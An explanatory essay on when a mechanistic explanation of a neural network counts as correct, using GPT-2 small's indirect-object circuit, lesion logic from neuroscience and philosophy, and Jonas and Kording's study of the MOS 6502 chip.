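# When a mechanistic explanation of a neural network counts as correct

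## What a recovered explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve a task. Interpretability researchers try to recover that method and express it as an explanation, a statement of what each relevant part of the network does and how the parts together produce a behaviour. An explanation can be detailed and plausible but still wrong, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations among the field's persistent problems.

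### How a transformer computes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the model assigns a higher probability to that token coming next.

The model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on, each position in the text has a running sum of vectors, which researchers call the residual stream. The layers of the model work one after another. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and a block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). These components take in the running sum, compute something from it and add their result back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the sum at the end is

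*h*(final) = *h*(input) + Σ [attention output of layer *k* + MLP output of layer *k*],

with the sum running over all layers *k*. The model computes its logits from *h*(final). Because everything enters by addition, researchers can ask how much any single component contributed.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then mixes the values in proportion to those weights and adds the mixture to the running sum at the query's position. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to that token. An MLP works on each position separately.

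A component here is any part of a neural network that researchers can single out and intervene on, and a circuit is a subset of components and connections that someone claims carries out a behaviour. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a particular input. They change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers intervene on a component by overwriting its activation in the middle of a run and letting the rest of the computation continue. In an ablation, they replace the component's output with zero, its average or its value on an unrelated input. In activation patching, they run the model on one input and set the component to the value it took on another.

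### The indirect-object circuit

Since 2022, the field's standard example has been a circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

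A simple procedure solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that a particular set of attention heads carries out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output. First they took one head at a time and replaced its direct contribution to the output with the contribution it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. For three heads, this sharply reduced the logit difference. They then looked for earlier heads that influence the queries of those three, found four, and continued in this way towards the input. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

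| Group | Heads | Assigned role, in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and so supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | At the end of the sentence, take in that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
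| Name movers | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

The total comes to 26 only with one duplicate-token head and two induction heads whose attention the authors themselves described as fuzzy.

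The evidence for the roles was uneven, though it was good for the name movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The team also calculated from the weights what they would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team tested the S-inhibition heads more elaborately, replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences to change separately which name the signal marked as repeated and where that name had stood. The results fitted the formula logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 when the name is random. Most of the effect therefore came from the signal about position.

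The evidence was weaker for earlier parts of the circuit. For the duplicate-token heads, the team relied mainly on attention patterns and listed checks on the weights that it had skipped for lack of time. The induction heads played a different role here than in earlier work, and the team did not establish how. It also did not study the MLPs in detail, although the model could no longer do the task when all of them after the first were removed. The team found the backup heads unexpectedly, when removing all three name movers cut the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

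This was an unusually full first description of a behaviour from end to end, and its authors were open about the gaps. Researchers still work from it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, uses the task and the named heads as its reference point.

### Parts, roles and units

Anyone who puts forward an explanation of this kind makes several claims at once. One is about membership, that these 26 heads matter for the task and the other 118 matter little or not at all. Another is about the role of each head, meaning what it takes in, what it does with it and what uses the result. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging results in the field, separates the two using the example of head 9.9, a head in layer 9. An ablation can support the claim that this head belongs to the circuit. The further claim that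 it is a name mover needs evidence that its weights suit the job and that the label yields predictions someone can test independently. The guide describes moving from membership to role without saying so as the field's most common overclaim. It gives no count to support that ranking, but the step is easy to take because researchers usually name a head after its supposed function as soon as they find it.

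The choice of units is also a claim, and one that is easier to miss. Wang and colleagues described the process in terms of whole attention heads at particular token positions. They could have chosen smaller units, and they noted that earlier researchers had described circuits in terms of directions in activation space, which are patterns across many neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the recovery of a mechanism into decomposing the network, describing the pieces and validating the descriptions. Decomposition comes first, so mistakes there carry over into every later description. Neurons and heads are the obvious pieces to use because they are built into the architecture, but a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so the network may well compute in other units.

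### What a correct explanation has to do

Three conditions follow from these claims.

- **Roles.** The explanation states the operation that each part really performs in the ordinary running of the system.
- **Prediction.** It predicts the results of held-out interventions, which are interventions whose results nobody used in forming or tuning it.
- **Units.** It describes the process in units that do the computing, and not in by-products. A by-product is a real, measurable pattern that accompanies a computation and plays no part in it.

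An explanation can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two, as some constructed cases make plain.

Suppose a network represents the position of the repeated name as a direction across several hundred neurons. A researcher catalogues the neurons one at a time, noting what raises each one's activation and which later heads take in its output. Every entry describes its neuron's role correctly, but the catalogue has no entry for the position because no single neuron carries it. The researcher chose the wrong units, so they can't use the catalogue to predict which name the model will output if a colleague replaces the direction's value with its value from another sentence.

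Suppose a team ablates thousands of random sets of heads and records the damage to task performance each time. The team notices that the damage rises and falls with the number of active neurons in the last layer, and fits a formula that predicts the damage from that number. The formula also predicts the damage from new sets of ablations very well, so it meets the prediction condition. But it assigns no role to any part of the network. Its only variable is a by-product, because no component takes that count as input.

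If heads are the right units, an account of the 2022 circuit that swaps two of the labels meets only the units condition. In this account, the S-inhibition heads carry the name to the output and the name movers hold back the rival name, so the roles are wrong. Its prediction is also wrong. If the S-inhibition heads carried the name, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same places should remove the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". When Wang and colleagues made that replacement, the logit difference stayed at 2.45 in Mary's favour.

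### Same outputs, different computation

None of the three conditions is about getting the outputs right. Any serious explanation has to do that, but it proves little, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. For example, two people can put the cards 4, 2, 3, 1 in ascending order by different methods. One uses insertion. She takes the cards from left to right and slides each into its place among those already in order, so her row becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4. The other uses merging. He sorts each half separately, which gives 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then combines the halves into 1, 2, 3, 4. The two methods give the same result for any starting cards, so an observer who sees only the finished rows could attribute insertion to both people and never be wrong about the result. Stopping each person before the last step would reveal the mistake, because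 her row would be 2, 3, 4, 1 and his would be 2, 4, 1, 3.

Two procedures are functionally equivalent when they return the same output for every input. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of sameness between algorithms, because infinitely many different algorithms match any given one on a finite set of inputs. Agreement on outputs alone therefore leaves a researcher with infinitely many rival explanations.

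In the strict sense, an explanation is faithful when it matches the computation that the network performs. The literature also uses the word more loosely. Wang and colleagues, for example, used "faithfulness" to mean that their circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it was ablated, a measure better called a circuit score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness. They define an explanation *E* as explanatorily faithful to a model *M* over a set of inputs *D* to the extent that the intermediate activations *E* gives for each layer closely match those of *M* on those inputs. By this standard, the insertion account of the second card-sorter rightly fails at the halfway point.

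A step such as "discard the repeated name" is not a vector, so a researcher applying the definition has to decide which activations match it and how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the required precision depends on what the explanation is for. The definition also compares activations only on ordinary inputs, where a by-product of the computation could match too. Later in the same paper, they also require the causal structure of the explanation to agree with that of the model at every stage, which a researcher can check only by intervening.

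The neuroscientist David Marr gave these distinctions their usual names in 1982. He held that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels: the computational level (what the system computes and why), the algorithmic level (the representations it uses and the steps it takes), and the implementation level (the physical parts that carry out those steps). Our card-sorters do the same task with different algorithms, and a computer running the insertion method would be another implementation of the algorithm that one of them uses. Engineers can describe a chip such as the MOS 6502 at all three levels. For a neural network, researchers know the lowest level completely, as a list of matrix multiplications, but have to discover the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* applies Marr's levels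 to the indirect-object circuit and counts the heads themselves as implementation. It finds the evidence strong at that level but only moderate for the algorithm, because other procedures might fit the same results. It rates the evidence for the task description as weak, because nobody had tested whether GPT-2 small has a skill specific to indirect objects or a broader one for tracking who is who in a text.

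## Why breaking a behaviour does not establish a part's role

The easiest way to find out whether a part matters is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Neurologists have long studied patients who lost a piece of the brain to injury or surgery, and researchers ablate components of neural networks for much the same reason. If an ability disappears along with the part, the part had something to do with it, but this does not show that providing the ability was the part's job. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers had worked out most of the reasons why before researchers began ablating attention heads.

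### Radios with parts missing

Richard Gregory, a British psychologist who studied perception, objected that when removing a brain area produced a symptom, neurologists tended to conclude that the area had been suppressing it. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, he compared this to removing a component from a radio. The radio may howl, but this does not show that the component was a howl suppressor. The remaining parts form a different system, in which each part works differently because its surroundings have changed, and the howl comes from this new arrangement.

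Radios often howl because some of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input and the amplifier boosts it again. Designers add components to some radios to prevent this feedback, so "howl suppressor" is occasionally the right description. But a radio can also howl after losing a component with a different job, such as keeping an amplifier at the right voltage. The howl may sound the same in both cases, so a listener can't tell from it what the missing component did.

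Gregory had made the argument in his first paper, at an early meeting on cybernetics. He thought the activity of a machine or brain could be described by the causal relations between its parts, but that removing pieces was a poor way to arrive at such a description. In *The brain as an engineering problem*, Gregory (1961) criticised the Gestalt psychologists for holding that these relations could never completely describe the activity of certain wholes.

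In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined a field of biologists trying to work out how to fix his broken radio, which had about a hundred components. They know only that a radio is supposed to play music, so they buy many working sets and remove components one at a time. Some removals only weaken the sound, but removing one wire stops the music completely. That wire is the only link to a long extendable object, evidently an aerial, which the field names the Most Important Component, or Mic. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object, presumably a second aerial, and shows that the radio needs it but not Mic. The student names the graphite object the Really Important Component, or Ric. The two camps argue, because some radios need Mic and others that look identical need Ric, until somebody discovers a switch that determines which one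 a radio needs.

Every removal in this story gave a true result. Mic was necessary in radios with the switch in one position and unnecessary in the others. The researchers mistook a fact about one setting of the radio for a fact about Mic. Finding the switch ended the quarrel but did not explain how either object picks up a signal.

Lazebnik allowed that a catalogue of such results sometimes helps with a repair, for example when one component is visibly burnt. It helps much less when several adjustable components are out of tune, because the fault doesn't show in their appearance or connections. He blamed biology's lack of a formal language. Biologists draw arrows between names, whereas engineers draw circuit diagrams with standard symbols and each component's key values, so they can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate how it will behave. The essay is satire, and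 Lazebnik conceded that it might exaggerate the weakness of purely experimental work.

Repeating a removal many times makes the result more certain but doesn't show what the part does. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few that have trouble only with video, finds that their damage overlaps at the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for video. She is right, but she could not build a video card or describe what it does with the data it receives. Brown argues that someone who understands how a machine works should be able to reproduce its function. These radios and computers are imaginary, but researchers have since removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip with a known design.

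### A box with four parts

A smaller machine makes it easier to see the different ways in which the inference fails. Suppose a box contains a battery *p*, two wires *a* and *b* that each connect the battery to a bell, and a wire *c* that connects it to a lamp. Behaviour A is ringing the bell, and behaviour B is lighting the lamp:

A = *p* and (*a* or *b*)

B = *p* and *c*

Removing one part at a time gives these results.

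| Part removed | Behaviour A (bell) | Behaviour B (lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works |
| *p* | Stops | Stops |
| *a* | Works | Works |
| *b* | Works | Works |
| *c* | Works | Stops |

An observer who can hear the bell but can't see the lamp measures a change only when *p* is removed, so she names *p* "the A part" and rules out the other three. She is right that the bell does not need *c*. But she has missed both wires that carry current to the bell and has instead chosen the battery, which powers everything in the box.

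The battery is a necessary background condition. Neither the bell nor the lamp works without it, and neither would a fan or buzzer added later. If the observer also measured the lamp, she would learn that *p* is not specific to the bell. She still would not know that *p* is a battery, because a master switch would produce the same row in the table.

She missed the wires because they are redundant. Either wire is enough on its own, so removing just one makes no difference, and their rows look exactly like the row for a loose screw. Measuring the lamp would not reveal the wires' role. She would have to remove both together. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has similar redundancy, since removing all three name movers did little damage while the backup heads could take over.

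Lazebnik's two aerials are a slightly different case. The switch determines which one matters in a given radio, so neither is a spare for the other. A researcher who studied only radios with the switch in one position would get clean, repeatable results and dismiss the other aerial as useless.

The table also assumes that removing one part leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that cutting *c* leaves a bare end that touches the metal case and short-circuits the battery. The bell then stops too, and *c* looks like a second power supply. The damage has spread to parts the observer never touched, as in Gregory's howling radio.

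Even the clearest result in the table shows only which ability was lost, not how the part contributed to it. Removing *c* stops the lamp and nothing else, so *c* has something to do with the lamp in particular. But *c* could be a wire, a fuse, a switch or a device that adjusts the voltage, and the row would be the same for all of them.

### Causes and components

Philosophers of science have tried to specify what an experimenter must show to establish a part's role in a behaviour. They define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in this sense. A mechanistic explanation shows how causes inside the system produce a regularity, whereas a purely descriptive model only records it.

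The most influential account of causes in this literature comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which treats causes as difference-makers. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y with other relevant variables held fixed at some values. The intervention must affect Y only through X. An experimenter who cut *c* and short-circuited the battery in the same movement would break this rule, and could not conclude that the loss of *c* silenced the bell.

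*The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide that applies the standards of neuroscience to neural networks, puts the most emphasis on the clause about holding things fixed. Under that clause, both wires in the box count as causes of the ringing. Removing *a* makes no difference to the bell while *b* is in place, but it silences the bell if the experimenter holds *b* fixed as absent, and the same is true with the wires swapped. The definition also correctly counts the battery as a cause, because the battery makes a difference to the bell. The definition was not meant to separate the parts of a mechanism from the conditions that let the mechanism run.

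In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. The part belongs if an experimenter can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and can also change the part's activity by intervening on the behaviour. For instance, damaging a rat's hippocampus impairs the rat's ability to navigate a maze, and setting the rat to run the maze changes its hippocampal activity.

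The guide illustrates the mutual manipulability test with a factory. Cutting the power line stops production, but the line is not a component of any particular manufacturing process. This is surely right, but it is harder to establish with the test than the guide implies. Starting a production run leaves the line's voltage more or less unchanged but increases the current drawn from it, so whether the line passes depends on which of the two is measured. To exclude the line, one has to add that it lies outside the factory, or that any other process would have drawn current from it in the same way. The battery in the box raises the same problem, but it can't be excluded by location because it is inside the box.

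A more basic objection concerns the downward half of the test. In *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016), Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that nobody can intervene on a whole without also intervening on its parts. A rat's navigation consists of the activity of its brain and body rather than causing it, so anyone who changes the navigation has already changed some of the parts directly. Craver had borrowed Woodward's definition, under which an intervention must reach its effect only through its target. If Baumgartner and Gebharter are right, Craver's downward experiments could never satisfy that definition. They called interventions that change the whole and its parts together fat-handed, after a hand too clumsy to touch one thing at a time.

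Craver replied, with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). They gave up the idea that the experimenter literally acts on the whole. When a researcher puts a rat in a maze and records the activity in its hippocampus, she is acting on the conditions that start the mechanism. When she damages the hippocampus and watches the rat get lost, she is testing the next stretch of the causal path. Both are ordinary experiments on a cause and a later effect. Together they support the claim that the hippocampal activity lies causally between the input and the behaviour, and Craver, Glennan and Povich define being a component in this way.

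The reply seems right about what experimenters do, and it removes the puzzle about wholes acting on parts. It also gives a better account of the battery. Suppose the box has a button for the bell. Pressing it sends a current through *a* and *b*, which rings the bell, so the activity of the wires comes between the press and the ringing. The battery's voltage was there before anyone pressed the button and hardly changes afterwards.

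*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a downward test for language models, which is to train GPT-2 small until it can no longer do the indirect-object task and then check whether the name movers have lost the weight structure that lets them copy names. The result would be worth knowing, but training can alter weights anywhere in the network, so Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection applies fully. An experiment closer to the 2021 reply would change the names in the sentence, record how a name mover's output changes, then make the same change to that output directly and observe the model's answer.

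Passing both of these experiments shows only that a part lies somewhere on the path between the button and the bell. The part could be a plain wire, an amplifier or a delay line.

### Two meanings of "function"

Saying what a part does on that path gives it a function, and philosophers have two main accounts of what a function is. Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. To find the heart's function, one chooses a capacity, such as circulating the blood, breaks it down into simpler ones and sees which of these the heart supplies. Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), defined a part's function as the effect that explains why the part is there. Karen Neander developed the biological version of Wright's idea in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defining a trait's function as the effect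 for which natural selection favoured it.

The two accounts treat the sound of a heartbeat differently. For Wright and Neander, thumping is not a function of the heart, because the noise does not explain why animals have hearts. Cummins's account excludes thumping only when the capacity being explained is circulation. If someone asks instead how the body reveals its condition to a doctor with a stethoscope, thumping counts as a function because it contributes to that capacity.

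"True role" therefore means different things on Cummins's account and on the historical accounts. For Cummins, a part's true role is the operation it contributes in a correct analysis of a stated capacity, so a question about a part's role is incomplete unless it names the capacity. Wire *c* has a role in lighting the lamp and none in ringing the bell. On the historical accounts, a part's true role is a fact about how the part came to be there. The part keeps that role when it breaks, which is why people can say that a failing heart is not doing what it should. That role may also differ from what the part is useful for today.

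Both accounts could apply to a neural network. Training keeps weight adjustments that reduce the network's errors, which is at least loosely like selection. A head's function could then be the effect that led training to shape it as it did. For the name movers, that effect may be much broader than handling indirect objects, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on general web text. But most interpretability work fits Cummins's account better. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that understanding a part's role requires determining its contribution within a larger behaviour.

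Removing a part does not establish its role on either account. On Cummins's account, the experimenter learns that the capacity fails without the part, but she needs the analysis of that capacity to know which step is missing. On Wright and Neander's account, she learns something about what the part does now, but has to argue separately about its history.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that a single deficit is weak evidence, so they developed a stronger design, the double dissociation. In a single dissociation, damage to one area impairs task X and spares task Y. This may happen only because X is harder, so that any damage would affect it first. In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs X and spares Y, while damage to another area impairs Y and spares X. A difference in difficulty can't easily produce both patterns, and neither can one general resource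 that both tasks draw on to different degrees. Tim Shallice set out this logic in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). In a well-known example, some patients can hold only a few digits in mind but learn new facts normally, while others have the opposite problem.

*The Neuroscience Lens* extends the design to any number of circuits. The researcher ablates each circuit in turn and records the effect on every task in a grid. If the circuits are specific, the large effects fall on the diagonal, which shows each circuit's effect on its own task. A row with large effects throughout indicates a shared resource, as the row for *p* does in the table above. The guide criticises most papers on circuits for reporting only the diagonal. For example, they show that ablating the indirect-object circuit harms the indirect-object task without checking whether it also harms an unrelated one,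 such as choosing the larger of two numbers.

In the box, removing *c* stops the lamp but not the bell, and no single removal stops the bell but not the lamp. Single removals therefore produce no double dissociation, even though the two behaviours use completely separate wires. A missing double dissociation may reflect redundancy, so it does not establish that two behaviours share machinery.

Damage can also affect two behaviours differently even when they don't depend on separate parts. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) studied a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. The input connections turned a word's spelling into a rough pattern of features, such as whether the thing named is alive. A group of clean-up units then pulled this pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. Damage to the input connections hurt the network's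 reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections hurt its reading of concrete words more. The usual reasoning would suggest that the network had one module for abstract words and another for concrete ones, but every word used both sets of connections.

The pattern arose because concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words in this network. These features supported one another, so the clean-up units could repair a damaged input, and concrete words survived the first kind of damage fairly well. But they also depended more on the clean-up units, so damage to those units impaired concrete words more. Abstract words, with few features, gained less from the clean-up and relied more on a good input. The dissociation was real and revealed something about how the network worked, but the network had no separate module for concrete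 words. Plaut also compared individual lesions of equal size and found that their effects varied, which is a problem for neuropsychology, where researchers often argue from single patients.

Despite his result, double dissociations still rule out the simplest rival explanations, which a single lesion does not. They support the claim that two tasks depend on two sets of parts to different degrees. Showing that each task has a separate module takes further evidence.

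### Silencing an area and destroying it

In experiments on living brains, the answer can also depend on how the experimenter removes the part. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared temporarily silencing a brain area in a trained animal with destroying the same area and waiting.

One study used rats that had learned a precise sequence of movements and songbirds that had learned a courtship song. Silencing the rats' motor cortex badly disrupted the movements, and silencing a small area called Nif in the birds badly disrupted the song. But after permanent lesions of the same areas, the skills came back without any treatment. The silencing results alone would have led a researcher to conclude that both areas were essential to the learned skills.

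Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that helps control the song. When the team suddenly silenced Nif in the birds, HVC began to work abnormally, although the team had not interfered with it directly. In birds with permanent lesions to Nif, HVC's activity returned to normal within days, and the song recovered over the same period. The team suggested that neurons in HVC had adjusted to the loss of input and restored their usual level of activity. Temporary silencing therefore broke the song largely by disturbing HVC, so the broken song did not prove that Nif supplied the song's pattern.

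Permanent lesions can also mislead. Another area may learn to do the missing work, and the recovery then hides the role that the lost area had. The case for HVC rests on a recording from the area downstream while the song failed and recovered, which neither kind of removal provides alone.

The birds' brains adapted to the damage, although *The Neuroscience Lens* describes a lesioned brain as a system that cannot. The guide is right, however, that a neural network has no time to recalibrate when someone ablates a component. The later layers still use the weights they learned during training, when the component was present. Ablation is therefore more like suddenly silencing Nif than like a lesion followed by days of recovery.

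## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip from an early games console as if it were a brain, whereas Lazebnik and Brown had only imagined their broken radios and computers. They disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, recorded its activity and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience. Because engineers know what every part of the chip does, Jonas and Kording could compare each result with the right answer.

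Many neuroscientists hoped at the time that bigger recordings and better algorithms would reveal how the brain processes information. Jonas pointed out a circular problem with this hope in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, a web page about the project. Researchers need data to tell whether an algorithm is useful, but they need a tested algorithm to tell whether the data are useful. They can avoid this problem by testing algorithms on data from a chip that people already understand.

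### The chip and the expected answer

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari games console used an almost identical version. Each of its transistors is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can pass between the other two. Members of the Visual6502 project had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this wiring diagram computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete map of the connections and a complete recording of the activity, and they could change anything, which is far more than anyone has for a human brain.

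The study used three games as the chip's behaviours: Space Invaders (1978), Donkey Kong (1981) and Pitfall (1981). The chip started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds with no player, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play and had no working joystick.

Before presenting any results, Jonas and Kording described what a satisfying explanation of the processor would contain. The processor repeats a cycle. An instruction fetcher gets the next instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. Registers hold the numbers in use, one byte each. An arithmetic logic unit adds or subtracts them, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. Each of these modules can be broken down further. For example, the arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made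 of logic gates with a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording hoped a good method would lead a researcher towards this description.

### Breaking every transistor

The lesion study forced one transistor at a time to stay on and tested whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
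| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The 186 transistors in the second row carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that any program might need. If breaking a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, the usual reasoning would call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording raised this interpretation and rejected it as "grossly misleading".

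A game is a list of instructions stored outside the processor, and different games use different instructions before their first frame. The 6502 can add in decimal as well as in binary. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong adds in decimal before its first frame. Damage to the decimal circuitry could then stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two, but it would also stop a fourth game that used decimal addition. The lesion result would be correct for the three games, but labeling the transistor by the game it stopped would misdescribe its role. Jonas and Kording did not test further games, but they thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for them.

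"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" mentions possible Space Invaders transistors as well as Donkey Kong ones. One of each would make a textbook double dissociation, even though the chip has no module for either game. This is a cleaner counterexample than Plaut's reading network, because nobody can suspect that the chip has such modules and that they have escaped notice.

The other rows are just as hard to interpret. The 1,560 transistors whose damage stops all three games could belong to the clock, the decoder or any other part that every game needs, like the battery in the box with the bell. The 1,565 harmless ones could be redundant, or could serve instructions that none of the games used while starting up. The type of damage also matters. A transistor stuck "on" permanently joins two points of the circuit, so it can put false signals on wires that other modules share.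 Some games may have failed because of this interference rather than because they lost the transistor's normal function.

Breaking parts in combination can correct some of these errors. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, started from the 6502 result and damaged every unit and connection of a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Cutting the connection that feeds neuron 0's output back into itself did more damage than any other single lesion. But removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections made almost no difference, so a researcher who removed only whole neurons would have dismissed the neuron as unimportant.

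Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations. For each part, they averaged how much the score changed when they removed it along with others, which game theorists call the part's Shapley value. Neuron 0 was the most important unit in the network by this measure. But the Shapley value measures only how much a part contributes, so they had to examine the network's inner workings separately to learn what neuron 0 does.

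### Watching the chip run

Neuroscientists also learn about neurons by recording them without interfering. They often plot a tuning curve, which shows how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching from off to on as the equivalent of a neuron firing. They compared how often each transistor switched on during Space Invaders with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen.

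A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of the tuning curves had the single peak that neuroscientists look for. The correlation was real, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspected that the game went through stages that differed both in what was on the screen and in what the chip was doing. A transistor could show the same curve if it helped to compute the brightness, used the result, or was merely active when the screen was bright.

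They next imitated an electrode that picks up the combined activity of many neurons. They added up the switching in one region of the chip, giving more weight to transistors near its centre, and smoothed the total over time. The traces looked much like brain recordings. Different regions had different rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportions found in brains. Some neuroscientists treat those proportions as an important clue to how brains are organised.

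The rhythms were real too, because a processor repeats many operations. But Jonas and Kording called the rhythms' particular frequencies and locations epiphenomena, by-products that reveal little about how information flows. No part of the chip takes a region's total switching as its input. All of these rhythms also came from one type of transistor, so a variety of rhythms need not mean a variety of components.

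Granger causality is a more ambitious method, meant to show which regions influence which. A researcher predicts the activity of region Y from Y's past, then from the past of both Y and another region, X. If including X improves the prediction, X "Granger-causes" Y. The version Jonas and Kording used also accounts for the other recorded regions. They applied it to five regions, each inside a circuit whose function they already knew, and drew an arrow for every influence the method detected.

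Some of the arrows were right. The decoder does affect the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and the registers affect the accumulator, the register where the chip collects the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong the method also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator on the other registers. Jonas and Kording could tell which arrows were right only because they had the chip's design. Even a right arrow leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know, such as what passes between the registers and the accumulator and what the chip does with it.

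The last method used all the transistors at once. Matrix factorisation looks for a few patterns that together account for most of the activity in a large recording. If *X* is a table with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, the method finds two smaller tables such that

*X* ≈ *WH*,

with no negative numbers in *W* or *H*. Each row of *H* gives the strength of one pattern over time, and the matching column of *W* shows how much each transistor takes part in it. Jonas and Kording asked for six patterns, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock and another followed the opposite phase of the clock. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

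This was the most impressive result from observation. The chip needs both the clock and the read-write signal to work, but they are common to every program, so finding them does almost nothing to explain how the chip adds two numbers or decodes an instruction. Jonas and Kording recognised the three patterns by checking them against a list of known signals, which a neuroscientist who found the same patterns in a brain would not have.

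The researchers also analyzed the chip's wiring. An algorithm grouped the transistors around three of the registers by their connections. One group contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and another controlled when the registers could use a shared set of wires. These groups match functional roles fairly closely, but the researchers again needed the chip's design to tell what each group was for.

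### How much the study proves

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a chip differs from a brain, and warned against generalising from one to the other. Brains are slower, noisier and far more parallel, and they evolved rather than being designed. But several differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer modules than a brain and only one type of transistor, and it does exactly the same thing each time it runs.

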